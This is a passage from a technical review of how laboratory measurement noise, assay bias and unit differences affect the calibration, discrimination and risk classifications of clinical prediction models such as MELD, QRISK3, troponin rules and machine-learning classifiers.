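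Statistical methods that correct a weight for measurement error can therefore worsen calibration. In the example, a correction would restore the weight of 1.2, which is right for noise-free results. At a hospital whose noise matches the development data, the corrected model would have a calibration slope of 0.96/1.2 = 0.8, while the uncorrected model would be perfectly calibrated. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) give a similar warning in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models* and recommend making measurements consistent when staff collect the data.

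### Effects on ranking

With a normally distributed input, the c-statistic depends on how far apart the two outcome groups are relative to their spread:

c = Φ( (mean₁ − mean₀) / √(var₁ + var₀) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In the example, precise measurements give Φ(1.2/√2) = 0.80. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers this to 0.78, and noise of 1.0 lowers it to 0.73. A constant shift changes both means equally, so it cancels out. Without noise, a stretch multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it has no effect.

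The formula also works for whole models, with the linear predictor in place of the single input. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on 9,298 Canadian heart attack patients, using a model with more than 30 inputs to predict death within 30 days. The formula gave a c-statistic of 0.849, and the observed value was 0.853.

Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, derived the same pattern and illustrated it with a model for blood clots in the deep veins. Noisier D-dimer results lowered the expected AUROC, but a constant error did not if it was the same in patients with and without a clot. According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), theirs was the first paper to treat measurement error as an obstacle to moving a model between settings.

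A shift is harmless to ranking only if all the ranked patients share it. On a shared transplant list, differences in bias between laboratories act like extra noise. If results ran 0.5 standard deviations high for half of the patients in the example, the c-statistic for the whole list would fall from 0.80 to 0.79.

Differential error can change the c-statistic in either direction. If the measurement raises results only in patients who have the outcome, the two groups' results differ more and the model appears to discriminate better. Van Calster and colleagues describe an extreme case: a model trained on hip X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78 for detecting fractures. Among patients matched on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, it was 0.67, and after further matching on hospital factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it was 0.52, barely better than chance. Much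 of the model's apparent discrimination came from how and where staff took the image, and another hospital is unlikely to have the same link between scanners and fractures.

### The 2019 simulation

Luijken and colleagues tested these predictions in 432 scenarios. In each, they simulated 2,000 patients to develop a logistic model and another 2,000 to test it, and repeated this 10,000 times. About half of the patients had the outcome. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2, compared with 1 for the precise measurement. Some scenarios added a shift of 0.25 or a θ of 0.5 or 2 to the test data.

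For models with one input, the results when only the noise changed were:

| Inputs at the new site | c-statistic, development → new site | Calibration slope | Brier score, development → new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.75 → 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| Equally precise | 0.70 → 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| More precise | 0.66 → 0.75 | 3.11 | 0.23 → 0.22 |

Each row averages three combinations of noise levels. For the less precise inputs, the reliability ratio predicts slopes of 0.63, 0.40 and 0.25, an average of 0.43, compared with 0.38 in the simulation. For the more precise inputs, it predicts an average slope of 2.7, compared with 3.11. The reliability ratio gives the correct direction and rough size of the miscalibration but understates it in both cases.

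Across all values of θ, less precise inputs gave calibration slopes of 0.25 to 0.43 and lowered the c-statistic from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73. More precise inputs raised the c-statistic from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78 but gave slopes of 2.16 to 3.16. The Brier score of 0.26 in the table is worse than the 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% risk, so doctors at those sites would on average get more accurate estimates by ignoring the model.

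The constant shift affected only the average estimate. It left the c-statistic unchanged and moved the calibration intercept to between −0.22 and −0.08. The effect was largest in models developed on the most precise data, because their larger weights meant that each unit of shift moved the estimate further.

Differential error led to miscalibration in all four highlighted scenarios. In one, measurements in the development data were noisier for patients who had the outcome, while measurements at the new site were equally accurate for all patients. The c-statistic rose from 0.66 to 0.71, but the calibration slope was 1.86.

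Models with two inputs showed the same patterns, and performance fell less when both sites measured one of the inputs the same way. This suggests that changing one assay will reduce the performance of a model with many inputs less than the single-input results imply, unless that assay provides most of the model's predictive power.

In these simulations, random noise did not change the average estimate, but that depends on how common the outcome is. When it affects half of all patients, overestimates for high-risk patients balance underestimates for low-risk ones. For rarer outcomes, the logistic curve bends upwards, so a reading that is too high raises the estimate more than one that is too low by the same amount lowers it. Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, found this effect in a simulated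 model that predicts diabetes from body mass index (BMI). About 9% of the men developed diabetes within ten years, and the most severe random error in height and weight raised their average estimated risk by 0.99 percentage points.

In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) extended the work to survival models, which predict when an event will happen. They simulated a million patients in each of 162 scenarios. When the measurements differed, the ratio of observed to expected survival ranged from 0.89 to 1.19 instead of 1.00, and the AUROC fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58. In the worst scenarios, the model was less accurate than giving every patient the average risk. A hospital can use quantitative prediction error analysis to simulate such differences before it adopts a model.

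### How a better instrument can worsen calibration

A more precise instrument at the new hospital improves discrimination, but the model is miscalibrated because its weights were fitted to noisier measurements. If the earlier example is reversed, so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at development and 0.5 at the new hospital, the model has a weight of 0.6 where 0.96 would be right, and the calibration slope is 1.6. The c-statistic improves from 0.73 to 0.78. But a patient whose value is 2 below the midpoint gets an estimated risk of 23%, although only 13% of such patients have the outcome. If doctors operate when the estimated risk is at least 20%, they will operate on this patient unnecessarily.

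Poor calibration is easy to miss when the c-statistic, the measure researchers report most often, improves. Luijken and colleagues point out that inputs are measured more carefully in clinical trials than in routine care, so testing a model on trial data may increase its c-statistic while making its estimates not extreme enough. A model built from carefully collected research data and then used in ordinary practice will produce estimates that are too extreme. Luijken and colleagues therefore advise developers to use measurements like those in the intended setting, even if more precise ones are available. Van Calster and colleagues add that using a model may improve the measurement of its inputs, which helps doctors but can distort the model's estimates.

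A slope below 1 is also the classic sign of overfitting, in which a model has picked up chance patterns in its development data. Analysts who see a slope of 0.6 at a new hospital may blame the developers' methods when the cause is a noisier assay. Shrinkage, the usual treatment for overfitting, reduces all the weights during fitting, but it didn't compensate for measurement differences when Luijken and colleagues tried it on clinical data in 2020. Analysts also commonly compare the spread of the linear predictor at the two sites to check for differences in case mix. This check is also inconclusive, because noise widens the spread even if the patients are identical.

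### Nine clinical examples

The simulations assume normal distributions and simple measurement errors, so Luijken and colleagues followed them with real measurements. They took data in which each patient had two versions of the same input, developed a model with one version and tested it with the other, then swapped the two. Because development and testing used the same patients, neither case mix nor the link between inputs and outcome could explain a change in performance. The nine pairs of measurements came from 5,914 women with ovarian tumours, 19,866 patients with colorectal cancer and 75 women in early pregnancy.

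Across all the tests, the calibration intercept ranged from −0.70 to 1.43, the slope from 0.50 to 1.67 and the change in the c-statistic from −0.08 to +0.08. Some of the results are:

| Measurement at development → at use | Patients | Intercept | Slope | Change in c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy hormone in serum → in urine | 75 | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Pregnancy hormone in urine → in serum | 75 | 1.43 | 1.67 | +0.08 |
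| Pregnancy hormone in serum, one test kit → another | 75 | 0.05 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Tumour part's diameter capped at 50 mm → no cap | 5,914 | −0.44 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| Affected relatives, first and second degree → first degree only | 19,866 | 0.41 | 1.05 | −0.01 |
| Largest tumour diameter → mean diameter | 5,914 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All the extreme values come from the comparison of serum with urine. The model uses the hormone human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG) to estimate the chance that a pregnancy is developing normally in the womb. On the model's logarithmic scale, urine results were higher on average than serum results (4.32 against 2.74) and more spread out, so switching from serum to urine combined a shift with extra noise. The estimates are very uncertain because there were only 75 patients. The 95% interval for the slope of 0.50 runs from 0.22 to 0.91, and for the slope of 1.67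 from 0.83 to 3.47. The switch from urine to serum is also a real case of a better measurement making predictions worse, since a version of the Brier score got worse even though the c-statistic rose by 0.08. The change in the Brier score was also within the margin of error.

The missing cap on diameter is stronger evidence. The developers had set any diameter above 50 mm to 50, a rule that users could easily overlook. Ignoring the cap gave a calibration slope of 0.71, with a narrow interval of 0.65 to 0.75, but lowered the c-statistic by less than 0.01. A validation study that reported only discrimination would not have revealed the problem. MELD has a similar cap on creatinine.

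Only one of the nine pairs compared two laboratory assays on the same type of specimen. Changing the kit made almost no difference in that pair, but the interval for the slope, 0.48 to 1.78, is too wide to rule out a serious effect.

### QRISK3 and data quality in general practice

Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in routine British records and did not find it. In *Examining the impact of data quality and completeness of electronic health records*, they applied QRISK3 to 3.6 million patients from 392 practices. General practitioners in the UK use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and decide whom to treat.

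QRISK3 was miscalibrated at many practices. For patients with a QRISK3 estimate of 10%, the risk after accounting for the practice ranged from 7.2% to 13.7% across the middle 95% of practices. To test whether poor data explained this, the team measured how often each practice was missing values for inputs such as blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. They also measured how far each input's distribution at a practice differed from that of the average practice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Data quality varied considerably between practices, but it was similar where QRISK3 overestimated risk and where it underestimated it.

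The team also let the weight of the linear predictor vary between practices, which gave each practice its own calibration slope. Practices that measured the inputs much more noisily than others would have lower slopes. The slopes hardly varied, and moving from one end of their range to the other changed a 10% risk by only 0.6 percentage points. Nearly all the variation between practices was in the baseline risk.

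A constant shift in an input could still contribute to the differences in baseline, because it changes the intercept and not the slope. Blood pressure is an unlikely cause, as the average for men was between 130 and 131 mmHg in all five groups of practices, ordered from those where QRISK3 most overestimated risk to those where it most underestimated it. Smoking differed most clearly, rising from 32% of men and 22% of women in the first group to 39% and 31% in the last. QRISK3 already includes smoking, so Li and colleagues suspect that the practices' populations differ in risk factors that the model lacks.

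The result is good evidence that measurement is not the main cause of QRISK3's local miscalibration, but weaker evidence that measurement differences are harmless. The researchers had no second measurement of any input, so they inferred misclassification from unusual distributions. They tested one slope for the whole linear predictor, which could hide the effect of a single poorly measured input. Age, which practices record almost without error, accounts for much of cardiovascular risk. About two thirds of patients had no cholesterol ratio, so the researchers imputed it, and the imputed values probably carry little of a local laboratory's bias. All the practices were in one country and contributed to one database. A model such as MELD, which depends on a few laboratory results and is used in different countries, is more vulnerable to measurement differences.

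### Simulated and real errors

The noise in the 2019 simulation is much larger than the noise of most laboratory tests. Creatinine has a standard deviation between healthy people of 15.6% of the mean, so noise of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations would mean random error of about 8%, 16% and 31%. By comparison, the analytical coefficient of variation (CVA) is 3.5% for the median Malaysian analyser and 6.1% for a poor one.

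These figures give a rough estimate of the slope for creatinine. Adding the within-person variation of 4.4%, which is the same at every site, gives a total scatter of 5.6% for the median analyser and 7.5% for the poor one, with reliabilities of 0.885 and 0.811. A model developed with the median analyser and used with the poor one would have a slope of about 0.92, much closer to 1 than the 0.25 to 0.43 in the simulation. The slope would be closer still in hospital patients, whose creatinine varies far more than healthy people's. Correlated inputs would lower the slope, because only variation that the other inputs do not explain counts towards reliability. If they explained half of the variance in healthy people's creatinine, the slope for creatinine's part of the estimate would be about 0.86.

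Rosella and colleagues used more moderate errors for BMI. When the reliability of height and weight was above 0.8, the c-statistic fell by less than 0.02, and the model passed a standard calibration test in at least 80% of simulations. Typical systematic errors harmed calibration more. According to a review they cite, people understate their weight by 1.7 kg and overstate their height by 2.5 cm on average. Errors of that size lowered the average estimated risk by about 0.9 percentage points in both sexes, around a tenth of the true risk.

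Inputs that depend on judgement can be as noisy as the simulation assumes. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, asks whether another diagnosis is less likely. Van Calster and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.50 between doctors on that question, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, because clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted as hormonal therapy.

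The simulated shift is realistic for laboratories. For creatinine, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations is 3.9%, close to the desirable bias limit of 4.1%, and two laboratories within that limit can differ from each other by up to 8.2%. The effect on risk estimates would usually be smaller than in the simulation, because the simulated input was unusually strong and multiplied the odds of the outcome by four for each standard deviation. An input that multiplies the odds by 1.35 has a weight of 0.3, so a shift of 0.5 standard deviations moves the linear predictor by 0.15 and raises an estimated risk of 10% to 11.4%.

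Some assays differ far more than creatinine methods do. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* describes a model built from studies that measured D-dimer by different methods and recorded it only as normal or raised. D-dimer was one of the strongest predictors, and its weight and diagnostic accuracy varied substantially between studies.

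## How laboratory error changes individual risk scores and alerts

An error of a few percent in a blood test usually moves a patient's MELD score by less than a point. The error changes a decision only if the score is close to a cut-off. Its effect on a hospital therefore depends on how many patients have scores close to a cut-off, and on whether the error is random or shifts every patient's score in the same direction.

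### From one result to the score

MELD multiplies the natural logarithm of each result by a weight. For small errors, the standard deviation of the logarithm almost equals the coefficient of variation (CV), so a result with a CV of 5% has a logarithm with a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying this by the weight gives the scatter that the result adds to the score:

| Input | Weight | Scatter in the score from a 5% CV (standard deviation, points) |
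|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 9.57 | 0.48 |
| Bilirubin | 3.78 | 0.19 |
| INR | 11.20 | 0.56 |

If the three errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.48² + 0.19² + 0.56²) = 0.76 points. The INR accounts for more than half of the variance and bilirubin for only 6%, so a more precise bilirubin assay would barely reduce the error in the score. A CV of 5% is realistic for creatinine, whose analytical variation and normal fluctuation together come to 5.2%.

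The three errors may not be independent. For example, a diluted blood sample lowers both creatinine and bilirubin. If all three errors always rose and fell together, their standard deviations would add up to 1.23 points.

The same calculation works for any regression model. Each input contributes its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its error, measured on the scale the model uses for that input.

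### The chance of crossing a cut-off

If measured scores follow a normal distribution around the true score, the chance that one measurement lands on the wrong side of a cut-off is:

P(crossing) = Φ(−distance / SD)

The distance is the gap between the true score and the cut-off, and SD is the standard deviation of the score's error.

The 2013 US guidelines recommended listing a patient at a MELD score of 15. Calculators round MELD to a whole number, so a patient reaches 15 at an unrounded score of 14.5. A patient with a true score of 14.9 is 0.4 points above 14.5 and has a Φ(−0.4/0.76) = 30% chance of a measured score below it. The example patient, at 17.47, is 2.97 points above 14.5 and has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a measured score below it.

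The example patient's position on the waiting list is less secure. A score of 17.47 rounds to 17, but an error of +0.03 would round it to 18. With a CV of 5% in each input, the rounded score would differ from 17 in 59% of measurements. Even a patient with a true score of exactly 17 would get a different rounded score about half the time.

These figures assume that 14.9 is the true score, which doctors never see. If 14.9 is a single measurement, it also contains error. The standard deviation of the difference between two measurements is then √2 × 0.76 = 1.08 points, and the chance that a second measurement falls below the threshold rises from 30% to roughly 35%.

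For a logistic model, the distance between a patient's score and the alert threshold has to be measured on the scale of the linear predictor. Suppose laboratory error in the linear predictor has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the alert threshold is a risk of 10%, which is a linear predictor of −2.20. A patient with a risk of 12% has a linear predictor of −1.99 and a 15% chance of falling below the threshold because of the error. For a patient with a risk of 30%, the chance is practically zero.

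Alert systems often recalculate the risk with each new result, and each recalculation is another chance for random error to trigger a false alert. A patient whose true score is one point below a cut-off has a 9% chance of a false alert on any one test. Over five tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alert is 39%.

The flip rate is the share of patients whose risk class or alert changes when only the inputs are perturbed. If scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, it equals the share of patients per point of score multiplied by the average absolute error in the score, which is 0.8 × SD for normally distributed errors. With 5% of patients per point and an error SD of 0.76 points, the flip rate is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.76 = 3%. About half of these patients move above the cut-off and half move below it.

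A constant laboratory bias shifts all affected scores in the same direction. Creatinine results that run 4.1% high, the desirable limit for bias, add 0.38 points to every score whose creatinine is within the formula's limits. If 5% of patients fall within each point of the score, 1.9% of patients move from below the cut-off to above it.

When bias is large, random error adds little to the flip rate. In this example, with a bias of twice the standard deviation, 7.6% of patients cross the cut-off without random error and 7.7% cross with it. Loh, Markus and Lim (2023) found this pattern in *Impact of analytical imprecision and bias on patient classification*, where they simulated combinations of bias and imprecision of up to 20% in a spreadsheet. Imprecision mattered less as bias grew, until bias was the main cause of reclassification.

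### Random error in the MELD score

Andersen, Röttger and colleagues, in *Analytical Performance Specifications for Input Variables*, collected 6,093 consecutive MELD scores from real patients, along with the underlying laboratory results. They then added random error to the creatinine, bilirubin and INR values to measure the effect on the scores. One simulation used the largest error that the biological-variation rules class as desirable, and another used the error of their own laboratory. They also ran the simulations on an artificial data set that represented the worst case.

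With error at the desirable limit, 0.92% of the real scores changed by at least one point and 5.5% moved to a different risk category. The 0.92% must refer to unrounded scores, because a whole-number score cannot change category without changing by at least a point. Most patients who changed category were therefore already near a boundary, and their scores moved by less than a point. Fewer patients changed category with the laboratory's actual error.

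In the worst-case data, 3.26% of scores changed by at least one point. Normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.47 points would produce that share, so the simulated error was smaller than in the 5% example.

The formula's limits probably explain much of the gap between 3.26% and 0.92%. MELD raises creatinine values below 1 mg/dL to 1, so for a patient with a true creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL and a CV of 5%, a measurement would have to be more than five standard deviations too high to change the score. *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation* reports creatinine below 1.0 mg/dL in 55% of 20,359 samples from German patients with advanced liver disease and in 41% of 251,637 samples from US transplant candidates. Errors above the upper limit don't change the score either, and the rules set creatinine at 4.0 mg/dL for patients on dialysis,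 who made up 10% of the US group.

If a patient's true creatinine is exactly at the formula's lower limit of 1.0 mg/dL, results that are too low do not change the score, but results that are too high add points. With a CV of 5%, random error therefore biases such a patient's score upward by 0.19 points on average.

Andersen and colleagues concluded that specifications based on biological variation were acceptable for all uses of MELD. The conclusion is sound for random error within one laboratory, but the noise they added averaged zero, so the study does not cover a bias that affects every patient. In a 2026 summary of her doctoral thesis, Andersen adds that the three inputs interacted in complex ways that made the effect of a given change in quality hard to predict, so she recommends simulation, particularly for complex models and for models whose algorithm the laboratory cannot see. Because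 MELD adds its three terms together, any interaction must come from the limits or from the way the three results vary together among patients.

### Bias in the MELD score

Differences between methods and laboratories change MELD scores more than random error does. The German and US samples above came from an analysis of the Jaffé creatinine method, which reads too high in many patients with raised bilirubin. The researchers developed a correction from their laboratory mixtures and used it to recalculate old scores. The original MELD score changed by one or two points in 8.8% of the German samples and 12.1% of the US samples, nearly always downwards. Changes were most frequent above 30 points, where patients are closest to receiving a liver. These percentages are not directly comparable with Andersen and colleagues' 0.92% because they refer to rounded scores, which can change after a tiny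 shift.

The evidence that corrected scores predict death better is mixed. Among the German patients who died, those whose scores fell after correction survived an average of 58 of the following 90 days, compared with 44 days for those whose scores were unchanged. This fits with the original scores having overstated their risk. In the US group, the averages were almost identical, at 67 and 66 days. Both comparisons include only patients who died, which is a weak basis for judging a score meant to predict who will die.

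*Impact of Different Creatinine Measurement Methods on Liver Transplant Allocation* compared the Jaffé and enzymatic methods on 1,013 samples from 445 patients. The Jaffé result gave a higher MELD score in 16.1% of samples, by up to 4 points, and the enzymatic result gave a higher score in 1.5%. Among patients with scores above 20, the Jaffé score was higher in 32.9%.

The INR can cause even larger differences. According to *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process*, INR reagents disagree in advanced liver disease because patients lack the various clotting factors to different degrees, and INR differences of 0.2 to 0.3 can change a patient's transplant priority. For the example patient, an INR of 1.7 instead of 1.5 adds 1.4 points, and 1.8 adds 2.0.

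In *Interlaboratory variability in assessment of the model of end-stage liver disease score*, Lisman, Van Leeuwen and colleagues sent samples from 15 transplant candidates to seven European laboratories. The average discrepancy in MELD was 4.8 points, mostly because of the INR. Independent random errors with a CV of 5% would have produced an average gap of about 2 points, even between the highest and lowest of the seven scores. Fifteen samples are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that simulating random error alone seriously understates how much a score can change when a patient moves to another hospital.

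### Bias in rapid troponin rules

Emergency departments use troponin to decide which patients with chest pain can safely go home. Under the European protocol, doctors can rule out a heart attack immediately if the first result is very low, or after an hour if it is fairly low and barely changes. The cut-offs differ by assay. For Roche's troponin T, the first result must be below 5 ng/L, or below 12 ng/L with a change of less than 3 ng/L over the hour.

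Saeed, Restan and colleagues, in *Analytical Error of Cardiac Troponin and Impact on the Performance of Accelerated* *Diagnostic Protocols*, tested how bias affects these rules in 1,493 Norwegian patients, of whom 12.3% had a heart attack or died within 30 days. Each patient had results from three assays. The size of the error came from a Canadian study in which 36 laboratories measured the same plasma pools every month for a year. Saeed and colleagues treated all of that error as bias, added it to or subtracted it from every patient's first result, and left the change between the two samples as it was. The table gives the percentage of patients whom the rules cleared, using the upper estimate of the error:

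| Assay and rule | As measured | All results too high | All results too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche troponin T, one sample | 29.4% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Roche troponin T, two samples | 67.3% | 55.7% | 75.1% |
| Abbott troponin I, one sample | 52.1% | 28.2% | 62.7% |
| Abbott troponin I, two samples | 60.7% | 47.6% | 66.6% |
| Siemens troponin I, one sample | 17.8% | 3.5% | 35.5% |
| Siemens troponin I, two samples | 52.5% | 40.2% | 59.6% |

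The effect is large because many patients have results close to the cut-offs of 5 and 12 ng/L. The median first result with the Roche assay was 6.8 ng/L. The 0% is partly because the team gave unmeasurable results a value of 1.5 ng/L, so adding the bias of 4.7 ng/L put even those patients above the lower cut-off.

The rules missed few additional heart attacks and deaths. When all results were too low, the sensitivity of the single-sample rule fell from 99.2% to 95.5% with the Roche assay, which means about six missed patients instead of one. It fell from 97.7% to 96.2% with the Abbott assay and stayed at 99.2% with the Siemens assay, whose very low cut-off leaves a wide safety margin. None of these drops was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are wide. For the Roche assay with the largest downward bias, the 95% interval runs from 90.2% to 98.3%, so a serious loss of sensitivity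 remains possible.

Saeed and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case, since real error is a mixture of bias and random scatter. The bias of troponin T within one laboratory is about 1 to 2 ng/L. Their results for a bias of 2.8 ng/L suggest that this smaller bias would change the share of patients whom the single-sample rule clears by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, which is still enough to alter how many patients a hospital admits. They cite another simulation that attributed all the error to random scatter and estimated that a single-sample rule would miss a heart attack in only 1 in 10,000 patients. Part of the difference between the two results comes from the assumption about the type of error.

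### A sepsis classifier under bias

In *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, Yesil, Talli and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a machine-learning classifier, on blood counts and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a marker of inflammation, from 104 outpatients and 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory illness. They then biased the white cell count, platelet count and sedimentation rate in 26 combinations, up to the largest bias that the specifications accept (7.7% for white cells, 6.7% for platelets and 31.6% for the sedimentation rate).

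The AUROC with the original data was 90.6%. Biasing one input at a time changed it by about one percentage point at most, and the worst combination of biases lowered it to 87.8%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This does not prove that the model is robust. The 95% interval for the original AUROC runs from 80.6% to 98.7%, about twice as wide as 211 patients should give, so the team probably tested the model on only a fraction of them. In a sample that small, a real loss of several points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference was within it.

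The AUROC is also a poor measure of harm from bias, because shifting every patient's score equally doesn't change it. If a bias adds 0.5 to every patient's linear predictor, an estimated risk of 10% becomes 15.5%, and every patient whose estimate was between 6.3% and 10% triggers an alert set at 10%. A 31.6% bias in the sedimentation rate might have had a similar effect on the sepsis model, but the abstract doesn't report calibration or how many patients changed risk class.

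The comparison was also easier than the task in a hospital, because outpatients differ more from acutely ill inpatients than patients with sepsis differ from others on the same ward. If most patients are far from the model's decision boundary, a modest bias moves few of them across it.

### A steroid score that varied less than its inputs

Combining several inputs can reduce random error. In *Robustness of steroidomics-based machine learning for diagnosis of primary aldosteronism*, Eisenhofer, Peitzsch and colleagues (2025) examined a support vector machine that turns seven steroid measurements into a probability of primary aldosteronism. In this disorder, the adrenal glands make too much of the hormone aldosterone, which raises blood pressure.

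In repeated measurements of seven pools of control plasma, the coefficient of variation (CV) averaged 12.0% for the steroids and 2.5% for the probability. The team also took blood from 77 patients on three days. The probability varied by 7% within a patient, compared with 38% for aldosterone alone and 46% for the aldosterone-to-renin ratio, the usual screening test. Two laboratories analysed the same 47 samples, and their scores agreed very well, with negligible bias.

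Some of this stability is real, because independent errors in seven equally weighted inputs partly cancel, which would reduce a CV of 12% to 12%/√7 = 4.5%. But combining measurements can also increase variation. The ratio of aldosterone to renin varied more than aldosterone alone because it includes the fluctuations of both hormones.

The rest may come from the probability scale. Probabilities from a support vector machine usually follow a logistic curve, which is flat near 0 and 1. On such a curve, the CV of a probability *p* is approximately:

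CV(p) ≈ (1 − p) × SD of the linear predictor

With an error of 0.5 in the linear predictor, the CV of the predicted probability is 2.5% when that probability is 95%, 25% when it is 50% and 45% when it is 10%. The average CV can therefore be low even if predictions change substantially for patients with intermediate probabilities, whose diagnosis is least certain. The flip rate at the score's decision threshold would show whether these patients are classified consistently, but the abstract does not report it.

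### Smooth models and decision trees

In a logistic regression model, any error in an input changes the risk estimate, usually by a small amount. A decision tree groups patients by splitting inputs at fixed values and gives everyone in a group the same estimate, so an error changes the estimate only if it moves the patient across a split.

Suppose that a tree splits creatinine at 1.5 mg/dL and estimates a risk of 8% below the split and 15% above it. If the measurement has a CV of 5%, a patient with a true creatinine of 1.48 has a 39% chance of a result above the split, which would nearly double the estimated risk and trigger an alert set at 10%. For a patient with a true creatinine of 1.2, a typical error doesn't change the estimate. In a logistic model whose risk rises smoothly from 8% at 1.2 mg/dL to 15% at 1.8, a typical error moves the first patient's estimate by about 0.9 percentage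 points and the second patient's by 0.5.

If the risk estimates from a decision tree and a smooth model rise by the same total amount over the same range of a lab value, small measurement errors change them by about the same amount on average. The tree concentrates the change in the few patients near a split. Bias has a similar effect. If the tree splits at a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, results that run 4% high would move everyone with a true value between about 1.44 and 1.5 across the split.

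Random forests and gradient boosting, the tree-based methods most common in practice, combine hundreds of trees that split at different values, so their estimates rise in many small steps, more like a smooth curve. A large step can remain where many trees split at nearly the same value.

### Noise and the COVID-19 classifiers

*Everything is Varied* (Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of model under noise and found by far the largest effect of any of these experiments. The study used records of 1,422 emergency department patients at two Italian hospitals, and 53% of the patients had COVID-19. The inputs were 18 blood tests plus age and sex. The seven model types were logistic regression, support vector machines, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, random forests, extra trees (a variant of random forests) and gradient boosting.

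The team trained each model on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest, first with the original results and then with random noise added to each blood test. They repeated the procedure 100 times. The noise combined analytical and within-person variation, and its size depended on whether the patient had COVID-19.

Random forests and extra trees performed best on the original data, with an AUROC of 0.87 and an accuracy of 80%. Every model did significantly worse with noise. The best AUROC fell to 0.69, from the support vector machine, and the best accuracy fell to 50%, below the 53% achieved by calling every patient positive. Performance dropped least for the support vector machine and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting is built from trees, yet it lost less performance than logistic regression, which is smooth, so smoothness alone did not determine how well a model handled noise.

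The noise described in the study seems too small to explain a drop of this size. For lymphocytes, one of the most informative tests, the noise in uninfected patients was about 2.1 percentage points, while the standard deviation between patients was 11.1, which gives a reliability of 0.96. By the formulas for normally distributed inputs, such noise should lower the c-statistic by less than 0.01. Creatinine was even more reliable.

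One possible cause is the liver enzyme AST. The table of noise levels lists its within-person variation as 52% for infected patients and 9.5% for uninfected ones. The related enzyme ALT varies by 5.1% in infected patients, so 52% may be a misprint for 5.2%. The experiment may still have used 52%, since AST was the only one of four tests whose distribution changed noticeably after noise was added. Noise that large would give almost 3% of infected patients a negative AST concentration.

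The noise formula may also have contributed to the fall to 0.69. It puts a standard deviation on the diagonal of a covariance matrix, where variances belong. If the software implemented the formula as written, the noise added to calcium, which averaged 2.20 in the data, would have had a standard deviation of about 0.28, more than the spread between patients of 0.17. Another team would need to reproduce the fall with independently written code before it could be treated as the normal effect of laboratory variation.

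### Training with simulated noise

Campagner and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust through noise-augmented training, in which they trained the support vector machine and gradient boosting on 100 noisy copies of each training patient's data. On noisy test data, gradient boosting then reached an AUROC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 79%, almost as good as the best models on the original data. Noise in the test data lowered the support vector machine's AUROC by 0.003, compared with 0.12 without this training.

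Three other methods represented each patient as a cloud of possible values instead of a single set of results. Two were about as robust as the models with noise-augmented training, while the third's AUROC fell by 0.08. These results are less convincing because the published procedure sets the width of each test patient's cloud according to the patient's true diagnosis. A model could use the width to infer the diagnosis, which a hospital would not know in advance.

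Noise-augmented training has no such leak at the test stage, but the team used the same noise for training and testing, including its dependence on diagnosis. The experiment shows that a model can adapt to noise whose size and form its developers know exactly. Real developers would have to estimate the noise at each hospital, and the method does not address a constant bias unless the simulated copies include one.

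The gain may also come with poorer calibration. If the simulated noise exceeds a hospital's real noise, the model's estimates will not be extreme enough, just as when a hospital has better instruments than the developers had. The study reports AUROC, accuracy and the F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct), none of which would reveal this miscalibration.

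## What happens when laboratory values arrive in another unit

A unit error can change a laboratory result 88-fold, whereas differences between assays often change it by only a few percent. For example, a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL at one hospital would be reported as 132.6 µmol/L at another. If no software converts the second number, a model built on mg/dL treats it as 132.6 mg/dL, a concentration that no patient could have. Errors that large are often easy to catch, but two- or threefold errors are harder to catch because the wrong value is still plausible.

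### Mass units and molar units

A mass unit such as mg/dL gives the weight of a substance in a volume of blood, while a molar unit such as mmol/L gives the number of its molecules, counted in moles. The conversion factor depends on the weight of the molecule. A mole of glucose weighs 180 g, so 1 mmol/L is 180 mg per litre, or 18.0 mg/dL. A mole of creatinine weighs 113 g, so 1 mmol/L is 11.3 mg/dL. Software therefore cannot convert a result from mmol/L to mg/dL without a record of which test it came from, as *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* points out.

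| Test | Conversion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1 mmol/L = 18.0 mg/dL | 90 mg/dL = 5.0 mmol/L |
| Creatinine | 1 mg/dL = 88.4 µmol/L | 1.5 mg/dL = 132.6 µmol/L |
| Bilirubin | 1 mg/dL = 17.1 µmol/L | 2.0 mg/dL = 34.2 µmol/L |
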